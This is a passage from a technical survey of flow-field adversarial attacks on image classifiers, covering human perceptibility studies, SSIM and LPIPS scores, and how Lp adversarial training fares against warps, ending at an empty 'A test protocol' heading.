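Limiting how far pixels move doesn't guarantee that a warped image looks natural, because people may miss a half-pixel flow in a lawn but may spot the same flow at once in a window frame. "Natural" also covers three properties. An image is realistic if it could pass for an unaltered picture. It is indistinguishable from the original if people who see both can't find a difference. Its true class is unchanged if people would still give it the original label.

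An image can have one of these properties without the others. A handwritten 7 with a slightly bent stem looks like ordinary handwriting and is still a 7, but anyone who sees the original can tell the two apart. The warped 4 that ADef made to look more like a 9 may also pass for ordinary handwriting, but a classifier that labels it a 9 is arguably right. For a robustness test, the true class matters most, because a changed prediction isn't an error if the object has changed too. Realism and visible differences matter when someone claims an attack would go unnoticed.

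### Realism: the stAdv study

Xiao and colleagues tested realism on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They attacked 600 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set. Each trial showed an original and its warped version side by side for 2 seconds, then gave the participant unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person could do at most 50 trials. The 93 participants made 2,740 judgments and chose the warped version in 47.01% ± 1.96% of them. Perfectly realistic warped images would be chosen 50% of the time.

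If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{2740}}\approx0.0096,$$

or 0.96 percentage points. The gap from 50% is 2.99 points, about 3.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in 1,000 repetitions. So the gap is small but probably real. However, Xiao and colleagues don't define the ±1.96. It is close to the 95% margin for independent judgments, which is 1.87 points. If it is a standard error instead, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance.

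The calculation also ignores that each person made about 29 judgments and each photograph received four or five. A sharp-eyed participant or a photograph with an obviously bent line pushes several judgments the same way. A correlation of only 0.05 between judgments by the same person raises the standard error to about 1.5 points. The larger error matters most for predicting how other people would do with other photographs. If nobody could see any difference and the program placed the warp on a random side, the choices would be independent coin flips, no matter who made them.

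A simple model converts the 47% into a detection rate. Suppose people notice the warp in a share $d$ of trials, always choose the original in those trials, and guess in the rest. Then $(1-d)/2=0.47$, which gives $d\approx6\%$. This could mean that people had a 6% chance of noticing each warp, or that 36 of the 600 photographs looked obviously wrong and the rest were flawless. The average is the same in both cases, so a study should also publish its results per image.

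Participants may have noticed a difference between the two pictures and still found both realistic, so the study doesn't show that the warped images were indistinguishable from the originals. It also didn't compare stAdv with other attacks. The paper compares stAdv with pixel-value attacks only through printed examples.

### Visible differences: the ImageNet-100 study

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked people whether two images were the same. They used ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

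The study covered seven attacks at three limits each. The table compares bounded stAdv with an L-infinity attack. The success rates are for white-box attacks on classifiers adversarially trained against the same kind of attack.

| Attack | Limit | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
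| Bounded stAdv | 0.025 | 8% | 28.1% |
| Bounded stAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| Bounded stAdv | 0.1 | 37% | 55.4% |

These results don't support the claim that flow attacks are less visible. The similar percentages aren't evidence by themselves, because Laidlaw and colleagues grouped the limits so that the attacks in each group would be about equally visible. But at similar visibility, the flow attack succeeded no more often than the L-infinity attack, and at the middle limits it was more visible and less successful.

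The difference between 17% and 11% is less certain than it looks. The paper reports about 1,000 judgments per limit but only 14,000 in total, or at most about 670 for each of the 21 combinations of attack and limit. If all 670 were independent, the 6-point gap would be about three standard errors. But each pair received about five judgments, and if those five always agreed, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

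The study also doesn't show how visible the attacks are on undefended classifiers, which both kinds of attack can fool with much smaller changes. The blank screen between the images probably hides small shifts. Without it, a shifted object would seem to jump, and people notice sudden movement easily.

The paper gives no unit for the limits of bounded stAdv. The instructions for its code, *perceptual advex*, set a bound of 0.05, also without a unit. The unit is very unlikely to be pixels, since a shift of 0.1 pixel barely changes most of a photograph, yet people saw a difference in 37% of pairs at the 0.1 limit. In grid units, the three limits would be 2.8, 5.6 and 11.2 pixels on a 224-pixel image. The limits could also be shares of the image's width, which would double those figures. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, ran a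 similar attack with a limit of 1.6 pixels on 32-pixel images, which is 0.05 of the width. Either way, the limits were probably several pixels, well above the 0.6 pixel that ADef needed on average against Inception-v3. Because this is inferred, anyone who reuses these limits should first measure the displacement in the code's output.

### What happens when people can look longer

Aydin and colleagues removed the time limit and showed 77 people an original photograph beside an identical copy, an stAdv warp or a warp from their own chroma-shift attack, which moves only the colour channels. Participants judged whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. They answered "the same" in 87.01% of cases for identical copies and 50.51% for stAdv warps.

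This 50.51% is a much worse result for the attack than the 47.01% in Xiao and colleagues' study. When people choose the more realistic of two images, as they did in that study, a perfect score for the attack is 50%. Here it would be about 87%, the rate for identical copies. If people who don't notice a warp call the image distorted as often as they do an identical copy (12.99% of the time), then they noticed the stAdv warps in about 42% of cases, compared with 6% in the two-second test.

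The longer viewing time probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also asked different questions, and Aydin and colleagues used their own implementation of stAdv. They tested only ten photographs, so two or three with obvious distortions could have shifted the result a lot. They report 1,860 judgments in total, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310, and the percentages fit the larger number.

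### What SSIM measures

Human studies are slow, so many papers report a computed similarity score instead. SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004 and compares two images window by window. For a window $x$ in one image and the same window $y$ in the other,

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

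Rows of four pixels show how SSIM responds to shifts.

| Original row | Change | New row | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | Every value 0.1 closer to grey | [0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9] | 0.98 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | Shift by 0.3 pixel | [0, 0.3, 1, 1] | 0.95 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | Shift by 1 pixel | [0, 1, 1, 1] | 0.53 |
| [0, 1, 0, 1], part of a longer pattern | Shift by 0.3 pixel | [0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7] | 0.69 |
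| [0, 1, 0, 1], part of a longer pattern | Shift by 1 pixel | [1, 0, 1, 0] | −1.00 |

Moving fine stripes by one pixel gives an SSIM score close to the minimum of −1, though the picture still shows the same stripes. By SSIM, as by the Lp norms, the faded edge is closer to the original than the shifted one. In practice, SSIM uses larger windows, typically 11 by 11 pixels, so a single edge affects the score less, but fine stripes still score close to −1.

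Averaging causes the opposite error. If a warp lowers SSIM to 0.6 in 2% of the windows and leaves the rest at 1, the image scores 0.992, even if the distorted windows cover a person's mouth. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), a paper on pixel-value attacks, also describes SSIM as a limited measure of whether people can see an attack.

### What LPIPS measures

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what a neural network computes from the two images rather than their pixels. For every position in the image, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the lists for the two images position by position, and combines the differences over all positions and layers. For example, if a warp changes a list from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart.

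LPIPS compares network features at matching positions in the two images, so a shift can change its score. But deeper layers summarise larger patches. In AlexNet, the early image classifier that many LPIPS scores use, neighbouring positions in the deepest of these layers are 16 input pixels apart. A half-pixel shift should therefore change the deep features much less than it changes pixel values at sharp edges.

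Laidlaw and colleagues found that average LPIPS distance tracked the share of pairs that people called different, with a correlation of 0.94 when they used AlexNet. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack. But the correlation is between averages, one for each attack at each limit, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can identify which individual images look wrong.

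Attackers can also exploit LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that change pixel values within an LPIPS limit. With the limit set to 0.5 for both, people said the original and attacked images looked different in 9% of pairs for one attack and 27% for the other. A low LPIPS score is therefore weaker evidence that a change is hard to notice when the attack was optimised against LPIPS.

Scores from different papers usually aren't comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of the score without learned weights and set limits between 0.25 and 1, while Aydin and colleagues report 0.021 for stAdv.

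### Combining a flow with noise

Jordan and colleagues used both scores to compare flows, pixel-value noise and combinations of the two. All their attacks were white-box, against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 that they had trained on the combined attack. The flow limit applied to the horizontal and vertical displacements separately. The table shows LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM multiplied by 100, as in the paper, and higher values mean more distortion.

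| Noise limit | Flow limit (pixels) | Robust accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2/255 | 1.6 | 22.03% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a flow of at most 0.4 pixel to the noise made the attack much stronger and slightly reduced the measured distortion. The distortion probably fell because the attack gains little from further changes once the label is wrong, so with two ways to change the label it needs less of each.

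In a separate test, Jordan and colleagues set no limits and made the attack minimise LPIPS directly. Noise alone and noise with a flow both fooled a noise-trained classifier on every image. Adding the flow lowered LPIPS by 32% and 1 − SSIM by 36%.

The two kinds of change complement each other because noise can alter flat areas and a flow can alter edges. Jordan and colleagues prove that, when noise is limited to $\delta$ and flow to $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1 pixel, combining them can produce images that neither can produce alone. This holds whenever the image has one pixel that differs from all its neighbours by less than $\delta/(2\varepsilon)$ and another that differs from a pixel beside, above or below it by at least $\delta/\varepsilon$. For noise of 8/255 and a flow of 0.4 pixel, these thresholds are about 0.04 and 0.08, and nearly every photograph meets both conditions.

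The flow alone had the highest distortion in the table by both measures. It fooled the classifier about as often as noise with a 0.4-pixel flow, but its LPIPS score was almost twice as high. Either the flow really looked worse, or the two measures exaggerate shifts in 32-pixel images. Jordan and colleagues didn't run a human study, so we can't tell which from their results.

### Where people notice a warp

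Translating or rotating an image keeps its straight lines straight, but a line bends if the sideways displacement rises and falls along its length. For example, the edge of a door might shift by half a pixel in the middle and not at all at its ends. If the displacement rises and falls evenly over 20 pixels, neighbouring flow vectors differ by only 0.05 pixel, so the smoothness penalty is small. But people are very good at noticing bends and breaks in lines, and under good conditions can see ones smaller than a screen pixel. It is therefore harder to warp buildings, furniture and road markings without people noticing than it is to warp grass or fur.

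Text has the same problem, and its strokes are also thin. If the two sides of a 2-pixel stroke each move outwards by half a pixel, the stroke becomes 50% thicker than those in the letters around it. Faces are difficult because moving an eye or the corner of a mouth slightly can alter the expression or make the two halves of the face look mismatched.

On low-resolution digits, the greater danger is that the warp creates features of the target class. For example, if the two uprights of a 4 are five pixels apart at the top, ADef's 3-pixel limit allows them to lean inwards until they meet, which turns the 4 into a 9. Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice such deformation in digits because ordinary handwriting varies in the same way, but this also means that a realistic warp can produce a different digit. None of the three human studies asked people to name the object, and none used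 MNIST or CIFAR-10, so they don't directly support displacement limits on those datasets.

### Hiding the flow in colour

People see fine detail mainly through brightness, so video formats store colour less precisely. Aydin and colleagues' chroma-shift attack exploits this by shifting only the colour. The outlines therefore stay in place, but colour spills slightly across them. The attack has no smoothness penalty.

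The success rates below are for white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 attacks could produce any wrong label, while the attacks on photographs from a 2017 competition had to produce a chosen one. The LPIPS averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | Photograph success | Photograph LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, each displacement component under 1 pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
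| Chroma-shift, no limit | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Carlini and Wagner's pixel-value attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Without a limit, chroma-shift succeeded about as often as stAdv with less than half the LPIPS distance. Its advantage was similar or larger on DISTS, a related score that also compares textures. People agreed with these scores, and in the study without a time limit they called 77.53% of chroma-shifted images the same as the original, compared with 50.51% for stAdv. After the same correction for false alarms, the share of chroma-shifted images they noticed was about 11%.

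Carlini and Wagner's attack also had a lower LPIPS distance than stAdv on both datasets. This is further evidence against assuming that moving pixels is less visible than changing their values.

Chroma-shift needs colourful images, so Aydin and colleagues left out 1,467 CIFAR-10 images and 97 photographs that had too little colour. Converting the input to greyscale removes nearly all of the attack, but it also lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 92.6% to 79.5%. The attack combines the brightness of one place with the colour of another, so the output isn't a true warp of the original. It can contain colours that appear nowhere in the original, or colours outside the valid range, which the program has to clip.

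### Hiding the flow in one region

SSTA, the 2023 attack, warps only the salient region of the photograph, usually the main object. The background stays unchanged, so a door frame or horizon behind the object can't bend. But people tend to look at the salient region first. SRAW, the radar attack, instead restricts warping most at the centre.

Restricting a warp to part of the image can improve its similarity score without making it harder to see. A warp that lowers SSIM by 0.10 throughout the image gives an average of 0.90, but the same drop in only a fifth of the image gives 0.98, although the object looks just as distorted. A tester should therefore compute SSIM or LPIPS on a crop around the warped region as well as on the whole image.

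The edge of the region needs checking too. If the flow is 1.5 pixels just inside the edge and zero just outside, the image may fold or stretch there. Fading the flow to zero over several pixels avoids a seam.

### A procedure for checking the images

1. **Draw the sample at random.** Choose from all the successful warps, not from the best-looking ones. Estimating a rate near 17% to within 3 points takes about 600 independent judgments. With five judgments per image and a correlation of 0.2 between them, that becomes about 1,080 judgments on 217 images. More images are usually more useful than more judgments of the same ones.

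2. **Show the image that the classifier received.** This means the saved file, not the attack's unrounded output. Enlarge small images and their originals by the same method, and state the size on the screen, because enlarging an image lengthens the displacements too.

3. **Check the true class first.** Show each warp alone and ask people to choose its label from a list, including "unclear". They shouldn't have seen the original yet, because it would give away the answer. Count the attack as successful only if most people still choose the original label.

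4. **Test for visible differences at two display times.** One second per image shows what a casual viewer would notice, and unlimited time shows what a careful inspector could find. Use different participants for the two tests, and report the results separately. If realism matters as well, ask about it as a separate question.

5. **Include controls.** Identical pairs give the false-alarm rate. The random flows that served as a control for blur also show whether the attack's flow is any easier to see than an arbitrary one. To claim that flows are less visible than pixel-value attacks, include a pixel-value attack with the same success rate on the same classifier. A few grossly warped images will reveal participants who aren't paying attention.

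6. **Report the results by displacement.** Group the images by their largest displacement, for example below 0.25 pixel, from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and above 1. Each group needs a sample of the size given in step 1. State the image size and the share of pairs that people called different in each group, next to the rate for identical pairs. The displacement at which the two rates clearly separate is a defensible limit for later tests on similar images.

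## Testing classifiers trained against Lp attacks

The resistance of Lp-trained classifiers to flow-field attacks varies widely across published tests. One white-box attack fooled a defended MNIST network on fewer than 7% of the images it had classified correctly, while another left a defended CIFAR-10 network with 4.8% accuracy. Differences in the displacement limit, the dataset and the method of searching for the flow probably explain most of this gap. The results also depend on how much access the attacker had to the network, which is unclear in the best-known table of results.

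### The stAdv table

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on classifiers trained with three kinds of adversarial training. The first used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a pixel-value attack that takes a single step of the full allowed size along the sign of the gradient. The second was ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images computed on other networks to the training data. The third used PGD. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table below gives stAdv's lowest and highest success rates on each network across the three kinds of training.

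| Classifier | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner's attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 32.6–48.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 46.1–50.2% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.5–3.2% | 0.9–1.0% | 28.1–30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 36.9–49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 29.6–31.7% |

stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of images on MNIST and 30% to 49% on CIFAR-10. The two pixel-value attacks mostly stayed under 10%, though FGSM reached 22.8% on the PGD-trained ResNet-32. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the three defences perform poorly against stAdv.

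### Signs of a transfer attack

Xiao and colleagues write that they generated the adversarial examples in the white-box setting, against models A, B and C and the two ResNets, and then tested the defences on them. Those are the names of the undefended networks, so the attacks were probably white-box on the undefended networks and only transfer attacks on the defended ones. For a different defence, which blurs the input, Xiao and colleagues describe a second attack computed with the blur in place. They don't describe an equivalent attack on the adversarially trained networks.

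On Xiao and colleagues' PGD-trained wide ResNet, FGSM has a success rate of 14.9% and Carlini and Wagner's attack 13.9%, far lower than white-box attacks should achieve. These rates are about what such a network would get wrong without any attack. Zhang and Wang also trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, and it mislabels 14.3% of untouched test images. White-box FGSM raises its error to 45.1%.

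Only part of the table supports this argument. The MNIST results don't, because low attack success rates are normal on MNIST even with white-box access. Alaifari and colleagues ran white-box PGD on two PGD-trained MNIST networks and succeeded on only 5.8% of images. The results for FGSM-trained classifiers don't support it either, because training on a one-step attack can make a network resist that attack but not attacks with more steps. Zhang and Wang tested such a network on CIFAR-10. FGSM lowered its accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.5%, but 20 steps of PGD lowered it to 58.4%.

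The argument therefore depends on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended networks' error on unmodified images or state explicitly which network's gradients they used to create the attacks. Good evidence suggests that they transferred the attacks from another network, but this is still an inference.

If it is right, the table is a poor comparison of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack and stAdv both used $\kappa=0$, which leaves their images at the undefended network's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary will often still give the correct label. stAdv's higher success rates suggest that its warps transfer better, but they don't show that warps beat pixel changes when the attacker has the defended network's gradients. Zhang and Wang found almost no difference when both attacks had that access. Their PGD-trained network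 kept 44.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 45.6% under their 20-step flow attack at 0.3 pixel.

The stAdv rates would also be lower bounds, since an attacker with the defended network's gradients should do at least as well. Such access made a large difference in Zhang and Wang's own transfer tests, which used a network trained on noise and flows together. That network labels 92.1% of untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 90.4% under flows of at most 0.3 pixel computed on an undefended network, to 85.2% under flows computed on a second network with the same training, and to 68.0% under white-box flows.

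Flows from the undefended network barely worked in that test, whereas stAdv's warps fooled defended networks on at least 28% of images. One likely reason is that stAdv has no displacement limit, so its flows may have been much larger. Zhang and Wang's network had also been trained on flows. Interpolation blur may have raised stAdv's success rates, but Xiao and colleagues report no random-flow control to measure this effect.

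The classifiers' errors on unmodified images also inflate the attack success rates. If the PGD-trained wide ResNet mislabels about 14% of unmodified images and the success rate counts all test images, the attack accounts for only about 17 points of stAdv's 31.6%. On MNIST, the correction is one or two points.

### White-box results

Three groups ran white-box flow attacks on Lp-trained classifiers and also reported accuracy on untouched images. Alaifari and colleagues used ADef, and Zhang and Wang used their projected gradient attack. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 200 steps of bounded stAdv on ResNet-50 networks, one of which was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly trades off accuracy on untouched images against robustness.

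| Test | Training | Flow limit | Accuracy on untouched images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaifari and colleagues, MNIST-A | L-infinity | 3 pixels | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| Alaifari and colleagues, MNIST-B | L-infinity | 3 pixels | 98.7% | 78.6% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.3 pixel | 85.7% | 45.6% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 0.3 pixel | 59.9% | 24.6% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | not given in pixels | 86.8% | 4.8% |
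| | L-infinity, TRADES | same | 84.9% | 9.2% |
| | L2 | same | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 0.05, unit not given | 81.7% | 4.6% |
| | L2 | same | 75.3% | 22.8% |

Alaifari and colleagues report attack success rates of 6.67% for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B among correctly classified images. The table converts these to robust accuracy. Normally trained networks kept at most 0.5% accuracy in the same tests, so Lp training helped in every case, with gains ranging from about 5 percentage points to more than 90.

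Zhang and Wang also combined a flow of at most 0.3 pixel with noise of at most 8/255. Each step of this attack updates the flow, recomputes the image, and then updates the noise. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on CIFAR-100.

The combined attack does more damage than the separate results would suggest. If the flow attack and the noise attack succeeded independently on CIFAR-10 images, about 24% of the test images would survive both. The true figure is probably higher, because images near the border between two labels should be vulnerable to both attacks. The combined attack therefore probably fools many images that neither the flow nor the noise could fool alone.

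The network trained on a one-step pixel-value attack did better, with 53.7% accuracy under the flow and 35.8% under the combination. But FGSM barely affects this network, which suggests that its gradients don't guide an attacker well. A longer search or more random starts might lower these figures.

### Why Lp training helps against small flows

To first order, a small flow affects the classifier like noise that appears only at edges and in texture. Training against Lp attacks makes the logits less sensitive to changes in pixel values, whether noise or a warp causes them.

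It is possible to estimate how much noise a given flow is worth. Take a greyscale image, and let $g_p$ be the derivative of the attacker's score with respect to pixel $p$. To first order, noise of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can raise the score by $\varepsilon\sum_p|g_p|$. A flow with displacement limit $\delta$ can raise it by $\delta\sum_p|g_p|\,\|\nabla x_p\|$. The two are equal when

$$\varepsilon=\delta\,\bar G,\qquad \bar G=\frac{\sum_p|g_p|\,\|\nabla x_p\|}{\sum_p|g_p|}.$$

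$\bar G$ is the average steepness of the image, weighted toward the pixels that affect the score most. If it is 0.1 per pixel, a flow of 0.3 pixel is equivalent to noise of 0.03, which is close to 8/255. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, but it would explain why Zhang and Wang's two attacks left nearly the same accuracy.

The average hides the sharpest edges, where even a tiny flow leaves the training ball. The worst case is a black pixel surrounded by white ones. A diagonal displacement of length $d$ changes its value by

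$$\sqrt2\,d-\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the usual choice for MNIST training, every warp with displacements up to 0.23 pixel therefore stays inside the ball. The threshold is 0.022 pixel for 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and 0.011 for 4/255. The range of displacements that training fully covers is thus about ten times larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, which probably contributes to the MNIST networks' better results.

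An L2 limit suits warps better than an L-infinity limit because it allows large changes in a few places. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2 attack on ImageNet-100 had a limit of 4.7 for pixel values from 0 to 1. That limit allows a change of 0.1 in all three colour channels of about 740 pixels, slightly more than the number along three edges running the full height of a 224-pixel image. Shifting three full-contrast edges by 0.1 pixel would therefore stay within the L2 limit, but the changes would be about six times an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

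This fits the ImageNet-100 results, where the L2-trained network kept 22.8% accuracy under bounded stAdv and the L-infinity-trained one kept 4.6%. On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained network was only 3 points ahead of the ordinary L-infinity-trained one and slightly behind the one trained with TRADES. L2 training is therefore a sensible choice against flow-based attacks, but it does not reliably do better than L-infinity training.

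Adversarial training on a pixel-value attack does not always protect a network against stAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another ImageNet-100 network on an attack that alters an image's JPEG frequency coefficients. Its accuracy was 74.8% under that attack and 0.3% under bounded stAdv.

### Why the protection runs out

The equivalent noise grows in proportion to the displacement. With the same illustrative steepness of 0.1, a flow of 0.9 pixel is equivalent to noise of about 23/255, nearly three times the limit used to train the CIFAR-10 networks.

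The first-order rule also fails at larger displacements. With a displacement of 3 pixels, a pixel may take its value from a different part of the object, and a line one pixel wide can move entirely off its old position. Low sensitivity to faint noise gives little reason to expect that a classifier will handle the new arrangement of shapes correctly.

Raising the L-infinity limit in training can't solve this. At a limit of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image, and a classifier can give that image only one label. A useful limit must therefore be well below 0.5. But shifting a full-contrast edge by half a pixel already changes some pixels by 0.5, so a useful limit can't cover all half-pixel flows.

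### Explaining the spread

The displacement limit probably accounts for most of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 results. Zhang and Wang's PGD-trained network kept 45.6% accuracy with displacement limited to 0.3 pixel. Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network kept 4.8% at what they call the original bound for stAdv, although the original attack has no bound. If they used the 0.05 given in the instructions for their code, their limit was 0.8 pixel if that value is in grid units, or 1.6 pixels if it is a share of the image's width, either of which is several times Zhang and Wang's limit. Laidlaw and colleagues' attack also took ten times as many steps.

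Zhang and Wang's measurements on a single PGD-trained network support this explanation. They varied the limit and the number of steps, and accuracy fell sharply at limits of 0.5 pixel or less. A single step lowered accuracy considerably, and additional steps lowered it further.

The MNIST results don't fit this pattern. MNIST-A kept 91.8% accuracy even though ADef could move each pixel by up to 3 pixels, more than a tenth of the image's width, and the training ball covers only the smallest of these flows. The network may be much more robust than expected from its training, or ADef may have missed flows that would have fooled it, since it doesn't minimise the largest displacement and gets no gradient from blank areas.

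One comparison gives some reason to suspect that ADef's search missed flows that would have fooled the network. MNIST-B has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' model C, and both groups trained a copy with PGD. stAdv succeeded on 28.13% of images and ADef on 20.35%. If the stAdv result came from a transfer attack, an attacker without the defended network's gradients outperformed one with them. This doesn't prove that ADef missed flows within its 3-pixel limit, because stAdv had no such limit and the two groups trained their networks separately. Still, testers should check a white-box attack's search before trusting its result if a transfer attack succeeds more often.

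ADef's results on the two networks also differ by a factor of three, even though PGD succeeded almost equally often on both, at 5.81% and 5.84%. Networks that are similarly robust to noise can therefore differ in their robustness to flows. Alaifari and colleagues looked at how far pixels had to move in each image and concluded that only MNIST-A was truly robust to ADef.

Smoothing also contributes to the spread, because it weakens an attack at a given limit. ADef smoothed its MNIST flows with a filter half a pixel wide, while Zhang and Wang's attack has no smoothing.

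### The elastic benchmark

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing defences against attacks not used in training. Its benchmark has six such attacks: an elastic flow-field attack, a pixel-value attack whose size is measured by the sum of absolute changes, an attack on JPEG coefficients, and simulated fog, snow and striped texture.

The elastic attack adapts stAdv to larger images by smoothing the flow directly. The optimiser adjusts a rough field $W$, whose horizontal and vertical components are each limited to $\varepsilon$ pixels. A Gaussian filter then blurs $W$ to give the flow $V$ that warps the image. For a 224-pixel image, the filter covers 25 by 25 pixels and has a standard deviation of about 3.

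Each vector in $V$ is a weighted average of nearby vectors in $W$, so its components can't exceed $\varepsilon$ either, though a diagonal vector can be up to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ long. The displacement is usually smaller than the limit, because neighbouring vectors in $W$ that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, if the limit on $W$ is 4, two equally weighted vectors (4, 0) and (−2, 0) average to (1, 0). A 4-pixel limit for this attack is therefore not directly comparable with a 4-pixel limit on an unsmoothed flow.

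Kang and colleagues gave each attack a random wrong label as its target and ran it for 200 steps. Cutting the steps to 50 made little difference to their results. Reaching a random target label is harder than producing any wrong label, which was enough in the ADef and projected gradient tests.

The benchmark uses six limits for each attack. At each limit, Kang and colleagues recorded the best accuracy they could reach by training a standard network on that attack. These are the values for the elastic attack.

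| ImageNet-100 limit (pixels) | Best accuracy | CIFAR-10 limit (pixels) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85.9% | 0.125 | 87.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 0.5 | 72.1% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 1 | 58.2% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 2 | 45.4% |
| 16 | 22.5% | 8 | 27.8% |

A classifier's score for an attack, called UAR, compares its accuracy with these reference values:

$$\text{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy at limit }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy at limit }k}.$$

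A score of 100 means the classifier does as well overall as networks trained on the attack. This makes strong and weak attacks easier to compare, but a single number may not show where a classifier fails. The ImageNet-100 reference values add up to 402.3, and the values at the three smallest limits make up 247.2 of that. A classifier that matches the reference values up to 2 pixels and gets every image wrong from 4 pixels onwards would still score 61.

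Undefended networks score poorly on the elastic attack. A normally trained ResNet-50 gets 24.9, an average accuracy of about 17% over the six limits. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101, scores 26.5, and the same design trained on about a billion images scores 29.4. AugMix, which trains on images altered by random mixtures of simple changes and uses no attack, raises the ResNet-50's score to 38.8.

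Kang and colleagues report that L2 training substantially improved the elastic score. The table below shows how Lp training affected the average score over all six attacks on ImageNet-100 and the score against the L-infinity attack, which isn't one of the six.

| Training limit (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Accuracy on untouched images | L-infinity score | Average over the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
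| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Doubling the L-infinity limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the L-infinity score by 6.5 points but lowered the six-attack average by 4.7. Testing only with the L-infinity attack would have led someone to choose the network that did worse on the others. But only one of the six attacks uses a flow field, so the average is weak evidence about flow-based attacks.

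Kang and colleagues' clearest result on flows comes from a ResNet-50 trained at a very large L2 limit, about 38. As expected from the comparison with noise, the network seemed to withstand the elastic attack at small limits but lost this protection at large ones.

### Newer classifiers

The white-box results above come from convolutional networks in papers that first appeared between 2018 and 2020, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a current vision transformer or vision-language model would do. STBA's query-only results against Lp-trained classifiers are from 2024, but they don't use a single displacement limit.

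The same attacks can run on newer designs as long as the tester has the gradients. A vision-language model can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each label and choosing the best match. The attack uses the match scores in place of logits. Rewording the descriptions changes those scores, so the tester should choose the wording before the attack and publish it. Many of these models also resize their input, so the tester has to report whether the attack displaces pixels before or after resizing.

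### A test protocol
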